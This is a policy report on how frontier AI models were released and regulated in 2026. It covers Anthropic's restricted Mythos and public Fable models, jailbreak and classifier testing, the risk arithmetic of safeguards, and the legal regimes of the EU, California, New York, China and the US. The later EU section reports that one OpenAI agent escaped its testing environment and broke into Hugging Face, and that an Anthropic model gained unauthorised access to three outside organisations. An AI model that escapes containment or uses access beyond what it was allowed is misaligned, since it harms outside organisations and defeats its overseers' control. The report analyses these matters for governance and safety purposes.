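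Hosted access is easy to cut off. When a US export-control order took effect on 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended its two newest models for every user, and restored general access to one of them on 1 July. What users have already taken from a model is harder to recover. An exploit still works after the model that wrote it has gone offline, and a rival can train its own model on the hosted model's answers, which is known as distillation. Anthropic reports large-scale distillation attempts, and worries that somebody could release the resulting copies without safeguards. Distillation therefore makes hosted access less reversible, although a copy may well be weaker than the original.

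How much the developer can monitor depends on the records it keeps. An attacker can spread a project over many requests that each look harmless, and the pattern shows up only when someone compares them. In June, Anthropic therefore began requiring that all traffic on its most capable models be stored for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' cloud services. Some business customers cannot accept this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a planned alternative, in which automated monitoring runs on records that stay on the customer's own systems. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no stored records, so general access currently includes some use that Anthropic cannot inspect later.

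### What the developers' frameworks require

The safety frameworks mostly pair dangerous abilities with safeguards, and leave the form of release to the company's judgement. The 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, by contrast, included a table that pairs each level of danger with a form of release.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds:

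- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
- **Novel chemical and biological weapons.** The model could stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.** People rely on the model heavily, and give it enough access and independence that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading towards a later catastrophe.
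- **Automated research.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers, red-teaming, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the model weights. Trusted users can receive exemptions from the classifiers. For novel weapons, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider set of uses. The policy also recommends what the whole industry should be able to argue at each threshold. For known weapons, a developer should be able to argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. Earlier versions listed specific controls for each level, an approach Anthropic came to regard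 as too rigid.

The table of thresholds in Anthropic's current policy does not include hacking, the ability behind the company's best-known decision to restrict a model, so outsiders could not have predicted that decision from the table. The policy leaves Anthropic free to take precautions in other circumstances, but this gives outsiders little to hold the company to.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does include hacking. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. For AI research abilities, that review also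 covers large-scale internal use. Any of the three companies can release a very capable model to the public if it accepts its own argument about the safeguards.

All three also say in writing that their rivals' conduct can change what they require of themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped that approach. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

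Anthropic's current policy contains two promises to delay a "highly capable" model. While Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong argument that the model's catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument for their own models, Anthropic will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor that cannot make this argument, where the pressure to cut corners would be strongest. The promises also do not apply to a model that is dangerous only for hacking or weapons, because "highly capable" means that the model has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

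OpenAI's clause is narrower. If a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's clause, in the February 2025 version of its framework, is looser and lets the company make adopting its protocols depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

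The idea behind these clauses is sensible, since withholding a model achieves little once an equally dangerous one is freely available. But each company judges for itself when that has happened. Before Anthropic's rewrite, Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. OpenAI's condition that its standards stay above the rival's slows this but doesn't prevent it, because the rival may lower its standards again.

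Anthropic has at least made the argument harder to use without disclosing it. If it relies on competitors' models to justify going ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with those competitors, explain how far the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

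### From Mythos Preview to Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's 2026 releases are the clearest case of a developer changing the form of release as its safeguards changed. In April the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) puts the group at about 150 organisations. Anthropic said it hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

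Mythos' speed was a worry as well as its skill. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Defenders normally have some time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on unpatched computers. A model that writes exploits in half an hour could let anyone with access to it attack before most of that time has passed. If defenders get the model early, they can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable.

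On 9 June, less than three months after the preview, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it. Fable's classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they flag a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. More than 95% of early sessions involved no switch, and in those Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that at launch Fable handled requests about building advanced AI differently, by giving degraded answers.

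Anthropic had several kinds of evidence that the safeguards were good enough. The classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, though nobody tried to evade the classifiers in these tests. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. People competing for rewards spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first period of testing. UK AISI later broke the safeguards of OpenAI's Sol in every round, so its early progress on Fable deserved more weight than the other testers' failures. Overall, the evidence was a better reason to release Fable under close watch than to be confident that the safeguards would hold. Anthropic itself said that it could probably never rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and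 that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough for it to catch an attacker before large-scale use.

Anthropic applied broader restrictions to biology. It tested the model on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. The task was to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished results. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and Anthropic no longer trusted a narrow list of forbidden weapons questions to separate dangerous uses from legitimate ones. It therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including many from people with ordinary scientific purposes.

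The arrangement also relies on vetting. A plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes, describes vetting as a compensating control, meaning that the company examines a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use before it loosens a safeguard for that partner. In June, Anthropic matched the exemptions to users' needs. It lifted the hacking safeguards for security partners, while the programme planned for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the hacking ones. This is better than a single class of trusted user, because a hacker who steals a biologist's password still faces the hacking safeguards. Anthropic has not said how often its vetting admits somebody it should have refused, and outsiders cannot compare the risks of Mythos and Fable without that figure. OpenAI has a similar system and gives unrestricted access for security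 work only to vetted researchers, government bodies and companies.

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described one model under two names. Fable is open to all users, and Mythos is available to organisations that apply through verification programmes for security and the life sciences. In most of Anthropic's own applications, flagged hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5.

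A developer can also take a route between the two forms by selling a finished service built on the model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.2 to scan a customer's code for flaws and track the repairs. Any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without passing the security verification. The customer benefits from the model's skill at finding flaws but cannot give it arbitrary instructions. When attackers and defenders both want a capability, selling such a service may be a safer way to widen access than loosening the safeguards on the whole model.

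The boundary is less fixed than the names Fable and Mythos can make it seem. Anthropic tests how many of 1,829 previously published software flaws its models can rediscover. Mythos 5.1, a restricted model from the previous version, found 78.3%, while Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Anthropic now also requires security teams to apply for access to the advanced hacking abilities of Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5. This is the right response because the risk depends on what a model can do rather than on its price, but it means that the number of models with restricted forms will keep growing.

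### The safety margin and its cost

Because harmless requests shade into harmful ones, a classifier needs a cutoff. Anthropic divides requests about security into four groups: clearly harmless, probably harmless but with a small chance of harm, ambiguous, and plainly harmful. Asking for flaws in a piece of software is ambiguous, since both attackers and defenders do it, while asking for a chain of exploits is plainly harmful. Fable's classifiers aim to block everything except the clearly harmless group. The probably harmless requests they block form the safety margin.

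The margin protects well against minor jailbreaks, which unlock only the requests inside it. It does little against a jailbreak that unlocks plainly harmful requests, even if it unlocks only a single dangerous behaviour (what Anthropic calls a narrow harmful jailbreak).

When attackers are rare, safeguards can block many harmless requests for each malicious one. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 100,000 comes from an attacker. Ten million sessions would then include 100 malicious ones. Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, which would be fewer than 500,000 here. Even if the classifiers caught every attacker, they could interrupt about 5,000 innocent sessions for each malicious one.

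Whether that is too many depends on what the innocent user loses. A weaker answer is a much smaller loss than a refusal, so Anthropic can set a wider margin when it passes requests to Opus. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that people who complained about the interruptions should have compared Fable with using Opus for everything, since Anthropic would not have given them an unguarded Mythos. By that comparison, he argued, being sent back to Opus 5% of the time was still an improvement. This is persuasive for a programmer who occasionally triggers the classifiers, but less so for a biologist, who in June would have got an answer from Opus most of the time and gained little from Fable's release.

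Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interventions related to hacking. Pogorelec writes that in early tests of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer for hacking and 40% fewer for biology. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before.

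A developer can reduce blocks by raising the threshold for blocking, which frees harmless requests but also lets some dangerous ones through. It can also train a classifier that better tells the two apart, which need not reduce safety. Anthropic's statement implies a better classifier, but a percentage fall in blocks is equally consistent with a higher threshold. To tell which it was, an outside tester would need to attack the old and new safeguards with the same methods and effort, and the developer would need to publish both results. The percentages also don't show how often the classifiers still interrupt harmless work, which matters most to users.

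### Marginal risk, worked through with invented numbers

The marginal risk of a release, the expected harm it adds, depends on what is available without it. A capable model may add a great deal of risk compared with search engines and textbooks, but almost none if another developer has already published an equally capable model. Anthropic's policy uses the second kind of comparison, defining marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems add relatively little risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

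A simple sum shows how the form of release enters. Let N be the number of users, a the share of them who are capable attackers, and s the share of those attackers whom the safeguards stop. The expected number of attackers who can use the model's dangerous abilities is

N × a × (1 − s)

The following figures are invented to show how the parts interact. Suppose a general release reaches ten million users, and one in 100,000 is a capable attacker, for a total of 100. With open weights, the safeguards stop none of the attackers. A vetted release gives 5,000 users a model without safeguards, and vetting has cut the share of attackers to one in a million. The last two columns of the table show how many attackers a release adds if an equally capable model is already available. These counts are based on two assumptions: the same people would try both models, and getting past one developer's safeguards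 makes it no easier to get past the other's.

| Form of release | If no equal model exists | If an equal model is public, with safeguards that stop 90% | If an equal model is public as open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 vetted users, no safeguards | 0.005 | 0.0045 | 0 |
| General access, safeguards stop 99% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| General access, safeguards stop 90% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Open weights | 100 | 90 | 0 |

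With no equal model available, ten attackers succeed if safeguards stop 90% of them, but only one succeeds if safeguards stop 99%. This is why developers spend so much effort on the last few percent. The vetted release does far better than either, at 0.005 successful attackers, or one chance in 200 that there is an attacker at all. A general release would need safeguards that stop 99.995% of attackers to match it, and no test described so far comes close to establishing such a figure.

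Most of the vetted release's advantage comes from its small size. Even if the vetting were useless and the 5,000 users contained attackers at the same rate as the public, the expected number would rise only to 0.05, a twentieth of the figure for the better-guarded general release. A developer with mediocre vetting can therefore still reduce risk substantially by keeping the group small. The advantage shrinks as the programme grows, so each expansion needs a fresh assessment.

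The comparison changes once an equally capable model is public. If that model's safeguards stop 90% of attackers, ten of the 100 can already do what they want. A new general release with 99% safeguards would let through 1% of the remaining 90, adding 0.9. Publishing the weights would add all 90, so the existence of a safeguarded rival doesn't justify an open release. If the rival's weights are already public, all 100 attackers have what they need and another open release adds none. Restricting the new model would then mainly inconvenience legitimate users.

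An existing model counts as equal only if it is as good at the dangerous task when someone seriously tries to elicit the ability, and as easy for attackers to obtain. A similar score on a general benchmark establishes neither. The assumption that safeguards fail independently is also doubtful. If the same jailbreak works on both models, largely the same attackers will get past both, and the new release adds less risk than the table suggests.

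The calculation can also mislead when several companies use it in turn. Suppose that five developers each release an equally dangerous model with safeguards that stop 99% of attackers, again independently. An attacker who tries all five has about a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of getting past at least one. About five of the 100 attackers would now succeed, although each company could truthfully say that its own release had added no more than one. A regulator who assesses only the marginal risk of each release would miss the total. Anthropic partly addresses this in its policy by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the overall risk.

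The sum also leaves out how much harm each attacker could do, and one person with a working biological weapon may do more harm than a hundred who steal passwords. It treats the strength of the safeguards as fixed, although one published jailbreak could turn 99% into something much lower within a day. It excludes people who steal the weights, since they were never among the users, and harm that a model does without any attacker. It also doesn't account for time. An attacker on a hosted service may lose the account within hours, while one with open weights can keep trying indefinitely.

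The largest omission is the benefit of release. With one attacker in 100,000, the general release also reaches 9,999,900 people who are not attackers, and some of them repair the software attackers would target. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the measures of flaws found in scans of the Firefox browser compared with Mythos 5.1, and that each round of work with Claude models during the year had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Once Mozilla has fixed a flaw, nobody can exploit it, even with a stolen or open-weights model. So the harm from a later general release depends partly on what defenders did with the earlier restricted one. To invent one more figure, if Glasswing partners had fixed half of the flaws an attacker would have used, the single attacker who gets past Fable's safeguards might do about half as much damage. The benefit is smaller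 for software whose maintainers had no early access or whose users are slow to install fixes.

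## What must developers already show authorities before release?

Laws in the European Union, California and China now require developers to produce evidence about safety before or at release, in addition to what the companies' own frameworks require. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Of the four, only China requires official clearance before a public service opens. Its tests mainly cover the content a model produces, and barely address the hacking and weapons risks that led to the restricted releases of 2026.

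### The European Union's Model Report

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, reserves its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models for those "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer. A rough way to estimate that figure is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives

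6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵

The EU's rules would cover this model, but California's, with a threshold of 10²⁶, would not. The experts who drafted the EU's detailed safety rules doubted that the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would last. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years.

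Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains in more detail how to do this. Signing it is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies, and may face more requests for information because the authorities know less about its methods.

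Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must define measurable levels of risk in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain why staying within them is safe enough. It must also leave a margin in case tests understated the model's ability or attackers get around its safeguards. If the risk is too high, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. This works as a release gate, except that the developer sets the levels and decides whether the model has passed.

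The authorities can check that decision through the Model Report, which the developer writes for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report has to contain:

- the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- an account of how the developer made the decision, including any influence from outside evaluators
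- all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, with the method of elicitation and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards, their limitations, and how the security measures protect the model against the kinds of attacker the developer has named
- the developer's plans for the model over the next six months.

This goes further than most system cards. The random samples let an official see whether a low score came from a model that tried and failed or one that refused to answer. The first item covers much of what a safety case would contain.

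The timing is less demanding. A developer new to the system would go through these steps:

1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. It finalises its safety framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
3. It completes a full risk assessment before release, normally with outside evaluators.
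4. It gives the AI Office the Model Report by the day of release. If the office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead, and the full report up to 15 business days later.

A developer that used all the time allowed could therefore deliver its framework a week before launch and the full Model Report three weeks after launch. The schedule does not require the developer to wait for the AI Office's opinion.

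The rules on outside evaluators partly make up for this, because someone other than the developer should have tested the model by then. Kodama and Chen report that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access, enough computing power and, where security allows, a version of the model with few safeguards. Four weeks is enough for exams and much red-teaming, but the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran took twice as long. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

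After release, the developer must give independent researchers free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model again counts as similarly safe. The developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Their findings could therefore expose a poor assessment fairly quickly.

The Code also contains a form of marginal-risk reasoning. Its security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one they could download for free, as long as the developer compares the models' dangerous abilities and not just their general benchmark scores.

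### What the AI Office can demand or restrict

The duties on new models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, and still prefers to start with these. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to require information, access to a model and measures to reduce risk, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

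The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives officials unusually broad power to demand access to a model. They can ask for its weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also require the developer to switch off logging of what they do. This protects later evaluations as well as the current one, because a developer that could read the test questions might train its next model to pass them. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, after checking whether they have had contracts or other ties with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

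The same regulation gives the Commission something close to a power to block a release. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, so it cannot intervene simply because a model seems dangerous. But the Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risk, so evidently inadequate safeguards could count as a breach.

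The AI Office may not learn of a danger in time to stop a launch, because the full evidence may reach it only on release day or later. To stop the launch, it would have to learn of the danger from an earlier information request, an outside evaluator or a whistleblower. It can act more readily against a model already on sale, but this does little good once the weights are public.

The AI Office has used the gentler of these powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions. It later approached OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and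 an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In November the Commission sought further details, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

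It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act on what such a model does. People familiar with the matter described a counterargument to Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code supports this reading, since its signatories promise to assess risk throughout development. But the Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act and cannot extend it, so the lawyers' objection is serious. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules on release would not cover accidents during the tests that are supposed to come before it.

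The Commission may soon have to decide this question. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Before fining either company, the Commission would have to send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response.

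The AI Office also has to check what developers tell it, with few staff to do so. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 staff work on AI safety. The Code's drafters had called for 100 in the safety unit alone, with competitive salaries and fast recruitment so that it could compete with the UK institute for technical experts. An open letter that Uuk summarises, from several policy groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. That criticism seems right, because a right to inspect a company's weights is of little use without people who know what to look for in them.

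### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts stricter duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A model below the compute threshold is not a frontier model under this law, however capable it is.

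The main duty at release is to publish a transparency report. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must publish basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The law does not require particular tests or set a pass mark, and a developer that used no outside evaluators only has to disclose that.

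SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to Kodama and Chen, the dangers covered include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks by autonomous AI, and models that evade their developers' control. A model that helped thousands of criminals carry out small, separate hacks could do great harm without causing a single incident of that size.

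This law defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, excluding cases where it is shared mainly for evaluation. A company would therefore have to produce a transparency report if it gave a covered model to vetted partners for their own work, but not if it gave the model to government testers for evaluation.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and keep to it. This turns once-voluntary promises into legal duties, which is probably the law's most important effect on release decisions. If a company releases a model that its framework commits it to withhold, the state can seek a penalty. But the law doesn't penalize companies for writing weak frameworks, so it also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic's current promises to delay a model, for example, apply only under particular conditions about its competitors, and the state could enforce only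 those promises.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, which may include models never released to the public. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. None of these officials has the power to test a model or delay its release.

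California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $300 million. A large developer is unlikely to change a major launch to avoid a fine of California's size. It may worry more about the bad publicity from breaking its own published rules. Employees can help expose a breach, since the law protects staff who report one from retaliation.

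The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments adopted in March 2026 removed the ban and rebuilt the law largely on California's model. Under the ban, the state could have taken a developer to court over the danger of the model itself, rather than only over missing or misleading paperwork.

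From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report before or alongside each new frontier model. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* adds that they must file disclosure statements and quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk with a state office for financial services. Kodama and Chen note that the frameworks must be more detailed than California's, and that developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Faster reporting will help officials respond to accidents, but developers still decide whether to release a model.

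### China's assessment and filing system

China's rules focus more on the services people use than on the models behind them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. This requirement covers most public chatbots, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The rules do not cover research or internal use if the company does not offer the service to the public.

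A technical standard from February 2024 spelled out what to test, and a national standard has since kept the same basic approach. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive uses such as medical information. The company has to examine samples of its training data for illegal and harmful material and then run three tests on the model's answers:

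- **Acceptable content.** The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Required refusals.** From a set of at least 500 questions that the model should not answer, it must refuse at least 95% of those in the test.
- **Unnecessary refusals.** From another set of at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some on politically sensitive subjects, it may refuse no more than 5%.

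The last test limits how often a model may refuse harmless requests, which neither the EU nor California does. China is also the only one of these jurisdictions to set numerical pass marks.

The company submits its results to the regulator's provincial office, which tests the service itself, and cannot open the service to the public until the national regulator completes the review. The law calls this filing, but in practice it works as an approval. A company that builds a product on a model that has already been filed usually needs only a simpler local registration. Authorities can order a company that breaks the rules to correct the problem or suspend the service, and can impose further penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

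These tests suit a regulator that wants to control what ordinary users read, but they are a poor guide to catastrophic risk. A model that refuses 95% of prohibited questions passes, but at that rate someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). The tests also don't require developers to measure whether the model can break into a network or improve a novice's chances of making a virus. The 2024 standard told companies to pay attention to deception, self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons, but set no pass mark for any of these.

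Experts in China's policy community have asked for more than the current rules require. The Chinese-led report from the World Internet Conference recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that they set capability thresholds in advance and keep the means to roll back or shut down a model. China's regulator already has the power over release that this would require, and would mainly have to change what it tests.

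### How the regimes compare

OpenAI's Astra can write a full exploit for a hardened browser. If a model with this ability exceeded every compute threshold, its developer could release it in California after publishing a truthful summary of the test result, provided that the developer followed its own framework. In the EU, the developer would also have to justify the remaining risk to the AI Office, which could demand access and, if it found signs of a breach, restrict the model. In China, the regulator could refuse to allow a public service, but the required tests might never reveal that the model had this ability.

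The table sorts these regimes into the four strengths of gate. It leaves out the US federal government, whose reviews in 2026 were not based on a general law about releasing models.

| Regime | Publication | Notification | Access | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Summary of training content | Safety framework, Model Report and serious incidents | On demand, since August 2026 | Not needed, but the Commission can keep a model off the market in urgent cases if it finds an apparent breach |
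| California | Safety framework and transparency report | Incidents, and regular summaries of risk from internal use | None | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety framework and transparency report | Incidents, disclosure statements and quarterly risk summaries | None | None |
| China | Official lists of services that have completed filing | Security assessment | The regulator tests the service | Needed in practice before a public service opens |

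## What happened when the US government reviewed models before release in 2026?

The United States has no general federal law on releasing frontier models. In 2026, federal officials reviewed models mainly under agreements with developers and an executive order that made participation voluntary. In June they also used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

### CAISI's testing agreements

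The agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, came first, and those with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk. A year later NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, reported that joint testing with UK AISI had led both companies to make specific security improvements.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST said CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not yet been released. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

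All this gave the government access to models but no say over their release. NIST expected the work to encourage voluntary improvements, and its announcement mentioned no pass mark and no power to delay a launch. The White House was already considering something stronger. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted reports from the day before the announcement that it might introduce pre-clearance for new models.

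### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing the models that do well on it.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how well a model must do on the hacking test to count as a covered frontier model. No other ability counts, so the scheme would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking.

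Under the scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the government could have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to selected outside firms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the wording. Many accounts, including Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, mistakenly describe the period as the 30 days before general release. The difference matters whenever a developer releases a model in stages. Suppose a company plans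 to give a model to selected security firms on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Under the order, the government could have the model for most of August, before any of those firms. On the mistaken reading, its access would start in September, when the firms already had the model.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still comply with the order. The order doesn't require the developer to wait for an answer, and it doesn't set any interval between release to partners and release to the public.

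The order also required agencies to strengthen the defences of government computers and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Early access therefore serves at least partly to give defenders a head start. That is a sensible use of a month, but it is different from deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough for public release.

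The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This only prevents officials from citing that section as authority for a licence, and another clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licensing requirement on Anthropic.

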